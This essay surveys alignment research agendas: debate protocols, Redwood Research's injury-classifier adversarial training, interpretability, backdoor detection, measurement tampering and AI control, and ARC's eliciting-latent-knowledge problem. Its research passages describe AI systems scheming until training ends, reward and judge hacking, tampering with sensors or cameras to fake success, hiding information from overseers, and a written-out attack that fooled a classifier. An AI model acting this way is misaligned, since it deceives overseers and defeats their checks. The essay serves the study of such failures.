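The move from debate to evaluations changed the goal as well as the method. Debate was a way to train systems that people could no longer supervise, whereas evaluations help developers and governments judge how close such systems are. Evaluations can be useful even if nobody ever gets debate to work. The problem of obfuscated arguments was not a reason to choose evaluations in particular.

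Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, and in April 2024 he joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to know about the unsolved problems. He also thought technical work close to policy had even fewer people than other safety work, especially senior ones. Of the many people he asked for advice, all but one favoured the institute. He had a personal reason too. He thought safety research inside companies also speeds up AI, and although he found the arguments for doing it correct in many cases, he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He told TIME that companies cannot easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they want to.

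Two years later, Irving had changed his mind about part of this. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that when he left DeepMind he saw himself as setting technical safety research aside, because he thought most of the work he cared about was best done inside an AI company. He called this "a bad take". He now thinks some work does need a company's largest models, but that it is easy to mistake this for all the work that matters. He left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and co-founded a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Irving has announced a $160 million grant to it from the funder Coefficient Giving. Its first research areas include ways of supervising superhuman systems and agent foundations, which MIRI had stopped supporting two years earlier.

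Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that many safety researchers at AI companies should make the same move to government. He thinks each sees their own agenda as unique and so underestimates how easily colleagues could take it over. The companies already have many safety researchers, so one more person adds less there than in a government or nonprofit. This is sensible advice for people who identify too closely with an agenda, but it fits his own case less well, because he co-wrote the next two main attempts to repair debate.

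### Repairing the theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, introduced the first in 2023. "Doubly-efficient" means that the judge has little to do and the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a much more powerful liar. In a simplified form of the protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob works through the same steps and names one that is wrong, and the person checks it. In the hundred-step case, Bob repeats all 100 steps and finds the false one.

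This works only if Alice can write the whole argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that only another AI system could follow, while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. Researchers would therefore like to break a problem into smaller ones and examine only a few, but this brings back the obfuscated arguments. In the AI Security Institute's description of the difficulty, a liar with an efficient strategy forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem.

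In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to give each one a probability, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and bets on whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error that she cannot locate herself, her bets do no better than chance, so her expected reward is close to zero.

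It is now harder to ensure that an honest Alice can win. Suppose her 100 steps are all true and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Bob has rejected a true conclusion while being only one percentage point wrong on each step, so Alice has almost nothing to bet against. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. This rules out long chains in which every step matters, but can allow arguments with many independent pieces of evidence.

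*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. Bob may either win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of her smaller claims for further debate. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If Alice says that 66 do, and the true number is at most 49, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive.

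Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ. In the first case ρ is 4, matching Bob's one in four chance. After d levels of debate, his chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels that is 1 in 64, whereas checking every claim would mean examining 99³, or almost a million. The new protocol covers the same problems as the 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, but gives stronger guarantees. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice lies. In the new protocol, following the rules honestly is the best policy for both sides on every question.

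For the hundred-step argument ρ is 100, so the protocol would normally exclude it. Li and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that when each step depends on fuzzy human judgement, people should distrust an argument that fails if any one step is wrong. This is good advice in the social sciences but less reassuring in computer security, where a program may be safe only if every part of it is correct. The change saves the theorem by covering fewer cases, much like restricting Euler's formula to solids without cavities.

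This was more than a retreat, though, because the same paper proves that no protocol based only on asking for human judgements, without any knowledge of how people reach them, can need substantially fewer steps than this one. To cover more problems, researchers would have to make assumptions about human judgement. Systematic mistakes in that judgement would also be a problem for existing protocols, since a dishonest debater could learn to exploit them.

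### Debates between language models

The first experiments with people and language models had mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that short debates between people in 2022 did not make judges significantly more accurate. Later studies had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, an artificial way to make them better informed than the judge. Debate remained on some companies' agendas, as *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) records. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was, by its own account, the first to show that judges became more accurate when models were trained to debate, rather than merely instructed to.

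Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of doing the task well. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a second copy of the model criticised its answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

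The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when to stop training, so they need a method that does not get worse if they continue too long. But the result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of judge hacking by default. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which answers improved even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

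Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas advice from a single AI system did not help. However, random guessing would have scored 50%, and the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance. The results for AI judges matter because training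 requires far more judgements than people can provide, so companies would mostly use AI judges.

None of these experiments shows that debate can handle obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues used short exchanges about problems with known answers, which leave little room for a hundred-step argument with a hidden flaw. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy collapses, and that there is still no good solution. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full test of the prover-estimator protocol with trained language models. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

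AISI has nevertheless built on the idea. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case based on debate needs the premise that a system trained to win debates will be honest, which Barnes and Christiano had put in doubt. Their 2020 advice has held up fairly well, because most of the progress since then has come from theory and from experiments on language models.

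### Ought and Elicit

The nonprofit Ought, founded by the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, an idea called factored cognition. Debate assumes that they can. In one experiment, a series of programmers worked on the same problem for about ten minutes each, with only their predecessors' notes to guide them. If nobody could reason well this way, there would be little hope of breaking an AI system's reasoning into steps for people to check. Barnes and Christiano cite the factored cognition hypothesis as a foundation of their work.

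Ought later gave up these experiments to build Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and summarises their evidence. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Its leaders, who did not describe this as leaving alignment, argued that developers should supervise how a system reaches an answer and not just the answer itself. They also argued that a research assistant was a good place to develop systems whose steps people could inspect, and hoped that better reasoning tools would help society make decisions about AI.

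The product puts part of the original idea into practice, with far more users than any experiment could have had. But those users have little reason to pay for protection against a deceptive system. Barnes also dropped her experiments, yet METR's work is still directly about danger from AI. Elicit's contribution depends on whether it keeps its reasoning open to inspection even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. If a model that gave only final answers became more accurate and cheaper, a company with competitors would find it hard to justify keeping the visible steps, though a safety project would still have a reason to.

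## Redwood Research: two agendas dropped in two years

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began working on alignment in mid-2021 and had lost confidence in its first two agendas by early 2023. The first was adversarial training, which Redwood hoped would make a model so reliable that it never produced a catastrophic output. The second was mechanistic interpretability, which was just starting when Ryan Greenblatt joined in December 2021. Buck Shlegeris, one of the founders, had worked on the research that MIRI's leaders gave up in 2020. Around mid-2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt went over Redwood's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* and were blunt about their mistakes.

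### Keeping injuries out of stories

Paul Christiano, who had helped invent debate, also proposed Redwood's first project. Debate is for questions whose answers people can't judge. The Redwood project dealt with outputs that people can judge individually but that are too numerous to check. A company could pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that follow release. If one bad output could be catastrophic, the system has to behave well on inputs that nobody has examined. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led the project, explained to Daniel Filan how a scheming system could exploit the limits of this checking. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over, or misbehave at random but so rarely that it would probably get through training without being caught.

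In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which a model fails, add them to its training data, retrain it and repeat the search. The hope is that failures become too rare to find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Any injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe. Nobody can write a formal rule that identifies every description of an injury, so people had to label the examples. Ziegler thought this made the task more realistic, because developers won't have a formal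 definition of a real catastrophe either.

The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story fragments. Contractors then attacked it through a web page, writing fragments that contained an injury and watching the classifier's estimate as they edited. An attack succeeded if the estimate fell below 5%. The team used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful attacks, which produced thousands more. As failures became harder to find by hand, the team built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the estimate most.

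In one successful attack on the original classifier, the narrator claims to be fine, a companion points at the narrator's hand, and the narrator asks why. The new sentence begins "It's your only one!" A human reader realises that the other hand is gone, but the classifier let the sentence through.

Adversarial training made such failures harder to find. With the tool, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder. In the worst failure in a small sample from the final classifier, a character who has just arrived in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies only that he had died at some point.

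On ordinary text, though, the training made no measurable difference. Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100,033 new fragments, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two. Both did well because the team could set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above roughly 0.2%. This meant discarding more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters liked the remaining ones about as much as unfiltered ones. The strict threshold had therefore provided most of the reliability before adversarial training began. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with what the team had hoped for.

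### An overstated announcement

Redwood announced the work in May 2022 in a more confident tone, describing the trained classifiers as significantly harder to break and the project as progress towards techniques that could make deceptive AI substantially less likely. A reader objected that the effort needed to find a failure had only doubled, when he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Redwood estimated that finding a failure in the original classifier had cost about $8 of a contractor's time, so doubling the cost would not stop anyone who wanted to find one.

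In September, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen "well short of that target". After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a much worse failure. It began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with irrelevant words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

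Ziegler thought the team had made several avoidable mistakes. It had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst failures. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them reuse the same tricks. He suspected much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. If so, even the doubling overstated the improvement, because an attacker with a different style would have found the final classifier about as easy to fool as the original.

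He also came to doubt the task itself. The classifier was a small model that often failed because it didn't understand what it was reading. A larger model would have done better, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about alignment from the improvement. An AI system would need skill to cause the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers, for example by breaking into the computers it runs on and feeding its operators false data. A system that causes harm out of misunderstanding is a poor stand-in for one that would have to plan it. Ziegler suggested choosing tasks that only a capable model could fail.

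He did not think the project refuted adversarial training, since poor choices by the team could explain the results. People often defend the central assumptions of a research programme this way, and it was reasonable to do so after one attempt. The team moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which let it test ideas faster. After several months it had made less progress than it wanted and stopped. Two disappointing attempts are stronger evidence against adversarial training than one, although the same small group made both.

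Shlegeris blames the overstatement on competition with Anthropic, which had recently started and was trying to hire the same people. He felt that Redwood had to appear strong and competent. He now thinks Redwood should have relied on a reputation for accuracy, which would have attracted the researchers it most wanted. He recalls that many people criticised the announcement, and that Holden Karnofsky's criticism was the most helpful.

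Guarding a language model with a robust classifier later proved useful. Anthropic built constitutional classifiers, which stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests, and Greenblatt thinks Redwood should have attempted something similar in 2022 or 2023. But when Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether Redwood's paper had helped, Perez said it had little or no influence. Shlegeris thinks the main difference between the projects was that Redwood used a "dumb and fake" definition of failure instead of a real one. So the failure of the injury project is weak evidence against robust classifiers in general.

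### Expanding into interpretability

Redwood started its second agenda before it knew how the first would turn out. In late 2021 its leaders concluded that the injury project had gone well, a conclusion Shlegeris now calls premature, and split the staff between adversarial training and interpretability. Anthropic had shared unpublished work on the inner workings of small language models, and Christiano thought the direction was reasonable. Shlegeris also believed interpretability would suit his talent for inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks this was the wrong talent for the job and regrets giving it so much weight.

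Redwood was also growing fast. It had started with six or seven people and planned to double its technical staff every six months. By mid-2022 it had about 20, many of them interns. In December 2021 it brought about 40 people to Berkeley for a three-week course in machine learning. Shlegeris counts the course among Redwood's successes because many of the participants, perhaps most, now work on AI safety. He accepts that a lot of them would have done so anyway.

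Redwood's best-known interpretability result concerned how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model usually continues with "Mary", and the researchers traced the set of components, or circuit, mostly responsible for choosing the name. Shlegeris had encouraged them to look for a bigger circuit than anyone had found before. He thinks the paper helped the field, if only by showing that things would not work out as neatly as people wanted.

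### Putting a number on an explanation

An explanation of a network can be true and still leave out most of what the network does. Redwood developed a method called causal scrubbing to measure how much was missing, while researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on a related theory. The basic idea is that if an explanation is right, replacing everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation should not affect the model's performance.

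Suppose a model has read "Harry Potter" once in a text and now reads "Harry" again. Researchers notice that it predicts "Potter" and propose that one component does this by finding the last place "Harry" appeared and copying the next word. They also claim that nothing else in the text affects this component. To test the hypothesis, they first diagram what each part of the network computes and which information it uses. They then run the model on the original text and on a second text in which "Harry" was also followed by "Potter" but everything else is different. If the hypothesis is right, the component should do the same thing in both texts, so the researchers copy its activations from the second run into the first. For any part of the network that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they copy activations from a text chosen at random.

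They repeat this over many texts and measure the model's average error, L, at predicting the next word. The score is

score = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

where L_original is the error of the untouched model, L_scrubbed the error after the replacements, and L_random the error when all the activations come from random texts. If these were 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0, the score would be (4.0 − 3.6) / (4.0 − 3.0), or 40%. Copying the word after "Harry" would then be a real part of what the model does, but the explanation would fail to account for more than half of its performance.

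When Redwood's researchers applied the method to explanations people had given over the years, the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris says this "kind of shook us", because they had believed some of those explanations were good. Greenblatt thinks the problem is widespread. Researchers intervene on one mechanism, see the model's behaviour change, and report that they have found how the model does the task. They have usually found one of several ways, and many small mechanisms they didn't look for may together matter more.

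### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt's own interpretability research, most of it unpublished, was another reason for pessimism. He thought researchers tended to study behaviours that looked easy to explain. He wanted one that was important to the model and not especially convenient to study, so he chose how small language models decide whether the next word should be "is" or "was". This choice comes up often in ordinary text, and almost anything earlier in a passage can affect it.

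He studied models with two to four layers and rewrote their calculations as sums of simpler terms. In outline, a model's preference for "was" over "is" becomes

preference = Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖ + …

where aᵢ is the effect of word i on its own, bᵢⱼ the extra effect of words i and j together, and cᵢⱼₖ the extra effect of three words. The word "yesterday" might favour "was" by itself, for example, while a second word might cancel part of that effect. Greenblatt tried to understand the terms in each group and to find some that he could simplify or set to zero. He also read a very large amount of web text to see what set the models off.

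He found many small rules. For example, a model might pay slightly more attention to a capitalized word, and then another term would subtract part of the result. He could list such rules, but he found no short description of them. He saw no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine-learning model, which would have explained nothing.

The method also came to require much more computation. A passage of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 groups of three, and Greenblatt sometimes worked with fifth-order terms. He spent a lot of time on software to make the calculations feasible, and later thought that he and Shlegeris should have given up sooner and done something easier. He made the most progress with models specially designed to make the terms easier to separate mathematically.

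Nobody outside Redwood can check most of this work, and the models were tiny by today's standards. Greenblatt's impression is that larger models are easier to understand in some ways, but mostly not. He may also have been looking at the wrong level, just as someone who tried to explain a bird's flight atom by atom would find a mess even though flight can be understood.

Shlegeris argues that there may be no better level at which to describe a neural network than its own mathematics. Biologists can talk about proteins instead of atoms because a protein's atoms are bound together and interact far more with each other than with anything else. He doubts that a network's activations form similar clumps. If they don't, any much simpler description will lose a lot of information. The analogy doesn't prove this, and researchers could still discover useful units that nobody has thought of. Some years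 later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also lost confidence in full reverse engineering.

### The reconsideration of December 2022

By late 2022 Redwood was running another course, in which junior researchers tried out its interpretability methods. During the course's week-long break in December, Shlegeris spent some time walking around the classroom alone and grew more and more doubtful that interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort.

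The low scores were one reason. Another emerged when Shlegeris and Greenblatt tried to specify what good explanations would be for. They listed problems that researchers might be unable to solve without looking inside a model. For most of these, the best first project did not seem to involve explaining the model's workings to a human. For example, a team that wants to know whether a model is lying might train a simple detector on its activations without learning how the model produces the lie.

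Greenblatt also felt that the published literature had misled them about how much the field understood, though he says they may not have read it carefully enough. He remembers an earlier hope of translating whole models into human-readable code, and thinks the field has lowered its goals without clearly admitting it. They thought Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had a more constructive attitude, picking projects that could succeed and finishing them. Shlegeris respects this, but he and Greenblatt were more inclined to remember their original goals and be annoyed when they couldn't reach them. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability may be worthwhile, but for different reasons than he started with.

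Because of the change, some of the staff most interested in interpretability left, partly by their own choice and partly by his. Everyone working on adversarial training also left, mainly because that project was not going well.

### Simple methods win

In the first half of 2023 Redwood looked for problems where studying a model's internals would have a clear advantage over studying its behaviour. One was detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to see the misbehaviour, so it makes sense to watch the model's internals while it runs. Redwood started with complicated detectors, some using ideas from causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt says the team was slow to find this out.

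The team then worked on measurement tampering. Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a leaking pipe and relies on several sensors to check the result. The system could repair the pipe or tamper with the sensors so that they all report a dry floor, and the readings would be the same either way. Redwood built a benchmark, a set of test problems for comparing methods of telling real successes from tampering. Greenblatt had expected an easy project, but the team took a long time to find suitable problems, partly because the models available to it were not very capable. On the finished benchmark, very simple methods again worked best.

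A benchmark can be valuable even if its builders' favourite methods do worse on it than others. Greenblatt argues that without good benchmarks it is hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one, and Redwood had spent much of 2022 developing complicated methods without that evidence. Still, few people used the benchmark. Later that year, OpenAI researchers published work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a weaker model's imperfect labels. They cited Redwood's paper and used simpler methods and test problems. Shlegeris jokes that they got a thousand times as much attention. He regrets that Redwood made its problems so abstract to ensure that ordinary methods would fail, and thinks it could have chosen more natural problems on which access to the model's internals might help.

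### Twenty minutes at the end of a meeting

The idea for the next agenda came from a 2023 meeting with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. For several years, Shlegeris had given talks on what a responsible company should do if it had to build very powerful AI immediately. Cotra suggested spending the last 20 minutes of the meeting on what he and Greenblatt would do if they had to align AI systems right now. They found the discussion unusually productive, and Greenblatt kept working on the question, first for two weeks and then for about two months.

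He noticed that nearly all the promising measures he could describe clearly would stop an AI system from doing harm, or catch it trying, whether or not it was aligned. He and Shlegeris called this approach AI control, meaning research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It kept the first agenda's concern with rare, catastrophic failures but changed the goal, so a developer who succeeds at control may still have a misaligned system.

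This agenda began with a situation that developers might face, whereas Redwood had chosen interpretability partly because it seemed to suit Shlegeris. It also produced results quickly. An average of two or three people worked on the first paper for about four months, and by then Redwood had only four full-time staff. Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered closing the organisation and joining AI companies to put the ideas into practice. They decided against it, and Redwood grew from just the two of them at its smallest to 12 full-time employees by 2025.

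### Was the failure predictable?

In March 2023, before Redwood's work on control, outside critics published an assessment of the organisation. They argued that it had produced too little for the roughly $21 million it had received, and that it lacked experienced machine-learning researchers. They thought the failure of the injury project was predictable, because researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from changes too small for people to notice, with limited success, and Redwood was attempting the harder task of protecting against any change. They said that knowing this research better might have saved Redwood a lot of time and money. They also complained that Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on interpretability, with too little mentoring, just as it was preparing to drop the subject.

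The critics also reported burnout and sudden dismissals. They had heard about these in private conversations, so outsiders can't judge how common they were. Redwood told them it disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture.

In the discussion that followed, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, noted that about a third of the money had gone to running an office that Redwood shared with other organisations. He also said that a Meta model that judges the tone of a text had seemed to him much easier to fool than Redwood's injury classifier. This supports the claim that Redwood had done respectable work by the standards of the time, but the project had aimed far higher than those standards. Thomas expected most of Redwood's value to come from futures in which it did more useful research per dollar than it had so far, so he was in effect asking funders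 to bet on improvement. The later work on control makes that bet look better, though it doesn't show that Redwood had spent the earlier money well.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, gave a stronger reply. He argued that one could say the same of any ambitious project that fails, since people usually have reasons to expect failure. Colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but tackled it badly. It should have begun with the simplest case, he argued, instead of pursuing two ambitious goals together by trying to prevent a kind of failure that only people could recognise and to withstand an attacker with no restrictions. He also thought the team could have recognised within a month or two that its later approach was not working. Like the critics, he thought it had lost time because it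 didn't know the existing research, in one case by spending weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem.

Anthropic's later success with robust classifiers supports Steinhardt's view of Redwood's choice of problem. But the critics were right about the downside of continuing to work on it, and neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt disputes that Redwood should have stopped sooner.

### Small projects and large ambitions

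Shlegeris wishes Redwood had expected its first machine-learning paper to be bad. It would then have chosen a month-long project, published the result and learned from the whole process. So few people worked on AI safety at the time that there were plenty of small, useful experiments nobody had tried. He also regrets how Redwood approached interpretability. He compares the researchers of 2022 to biologists with the first microscope, who should have looked at many things and reported what they saw. Instead, Redwood kept developing general methods and testing them only a little. On reflection, he would not have done interpretability at all. He thinks Redwood's strength was working out how AI development might go and which precautions were easy enough that a careless company might still accept them.

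He also thinks Redwood should have worked out what it wanted to do before hiring so many people. The record on project size mostly supports him, although other factors also affected how long projects took. Redwood's main follow-up to the first control paper took 16 or 17 months, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt blame on divided attention, inexperience and people joining and leaving partway through. But luck had also helped with the first paper, because a convenient set of programming problems already existed, while the follow-up needed a realistic environment that was painful to build. Greenblatt concludes that a project goes faster when very few people are responsible for all of it.

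A larger Redwood might have succeeded with more experienced colleagues. Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah both talked seriously about joining, and Shlegeris believes either would have helped a great deal. Perez, for instance, liked to publish many things quickly. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now and would have had to overrule the founders on the right questions.

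Redwood now prefers projects that are clearly feasible, and Greenblatt worries that it has overcorrected and may be neglecting research that would matter enormously if it succeeded. He sees the same pattern across the field, where many people do modest work and others crowd into a few old, ambitious agendas in which one more researcher makes little difference. If a small share of projects accounts for most of the benefit, habitually choosing those most likely to succeed could be a serious mistake. A rule that every project must show results within a month would also rule out much of the research Greenblatt wants to see.

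His proposals include learning to read the reasoning of future models that may think in activations instead of words, and building tools that predict how a change in training data will change a model's behaviour. Neither needs a large team to start. For the prediction tools, he would begin with small models and predict the effect of removing one piece of training data. Researchers could then retrain the model without it to check the prediction.

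## Eliciting latent knowledge: a stalled problem and a second attempt

Redwood gave up trying to explain language models in terms people could understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers had worked on a related theory, still wants to explain them, but in a form that only a computer would need to read. ARC first worked on a different problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot verify the answer. It published a report on ELK in December 2021. A prize contest in early 2022 attracted almost 200 proposals, but none solved the problem. ARC then developed a more mathematical approach. David Matolcsi, one of its researchers, left in January 2025 because he no longer believed the approach could work. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, had left for the US government in 2024 and returned in 2026 to lead work on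 the same approach.

### The diamond in the vault

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a vault in which an AI system protects a diamond using cameras, locks and other devices. The system includes a predictor, a neural network that learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans may tamper with the cameras. For example, a plan could let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera displays a picture of it, and people watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

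The predictor might still represent the theft. To forecast footage accurately for many different plans, it probably has to model thieves and screens as well as pixels, so its activations would contain the information that the diamond is gone. "Knowledge" here means only that the activations contain such information. The predictor need not be scheming or have any goals.

An obvious way to get at the information is to train a second network, the reporter. It receives the predictor's activations, z, and a question, q, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People create many situations in which they are certain of the answer, and training adjusts the reporter R to reduce

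loss = Σ error(R(z, q), human answer)

where the sum runs over all these situations. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well. The honest one finds the part of z that represents the diamond and translates it into a yes or no. The other, which ARC calls the human simulator, works out what the cameras will show and predicts what a person would conclude from it. If the diamond is plainly there, both answer yes, and if a thief takes it in full view, both answer no. They disagree only when a theft fools the cameras, and then nobody has a correct answer to train on.

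More examples would not help, since the two reporters agree on every example that people can label correctly. If people label one well-disguised theft as safe, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the honest reporter. Training may also favour whichever reporter is easier to compute. A very capable predictor could represent the world in terms that have no simple human equivalent, which might make honest translation harder than imitating a person.

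ARC wanted a guarantee that training would produce the honest reporter however the predictor worked internally. A proposal was therefore refuted if anyone could conceive of a predictor for which training would produce the human simulator instead. This standard left little for experimenters to do. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, eregis (2025) recalls that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

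### Proposals and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each new submission to address every counterexample ARC had already added to the contest page.

According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the largest prize in the first round was $20,000, which went to Sam Marks for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. For example, a robber might steal the diamond ten times, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up the first time and half as long each time after that. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine robberies, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. Events in the vault hardly differ between the ninth robbery and the tenth,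 and the honest reporter answers both times that the diamond is gone. The human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe", because only the tenth robbery would fool a person.

Developers could therefore penalise abrupt changes. They would take pairs of situations whose activations, z₁ and z₂, are very close, and add

penalty = |R(z₁, q) − R(z₂, q)|

to the loss, where R is now the reporter's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. The honest reporter would pay almost nothing, while the simulator would pay heavily at the point where the deception starts to work.

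ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so their activations might be almost the same. An honest reporter for this predictor has to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty counts against it. Requiring the predictor to represent the world more smoothly runs into the problem that the world is not always smooth. A slightly harder push can send a ball over a ledge, leaving it somewhere completely different a few seconds later. ARC found no definition of continuity that would reliably make the honest reporter smoother than a dishonest one.

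Other contestants proposed rewarding reporters for informative answers. One approach was to reward variety, because the human simulator says "safe" after every well-disguised theft, whereas the honest reporter's answers vary with what happened. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the events that fit the footage. Another approach was to reward answers that help a second AI system do some task, which made-up answers presumably would not. The reporter could then hide useful information in its choice of words. Even if developers allowed only a few fixed answers and checked them for consistency, it could encode that information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. ARC thought this last strategy required an extra pessimistic assumption, so it gave prizes to the proposals that ruled out every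 easier one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The winners included Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate, Abram Demski of MIRI, and Nate Thomas of Redwood. Jacob Hilton, who shared one of the smaller prizes, is now ARC's vice-president of research. To win, a proposal had to survive only the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC was impressed by the quality of the entries but had already considered most of the approaches, and admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

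This convergence suggests that people ran out of obvious ideas quickly. But the contestants had all read the same report and had at most about two months, so their convergence is only weak evidence that no solution exists. Redwood's measurement tampering benchmark later tested a related problem on real models, and simple methods did best. But no benchmark result could give ARC the guarantee it wanted.

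### Explanations for computers

ARC's next approach, which did not need a reporter, started from the way mathematicians guess at facts they cannot prove. For example, one whole number in four is divisible by 4, and one in six is divisible by 6. Someone who presumes that these properties are independent will guess that one number in 24 has both, but the correct figure is one in 12. The guess is too low because every number divisible by 4 or 6 is even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so a sixth have both properties. Half of all whole numbers are even, so one in 12 has both.

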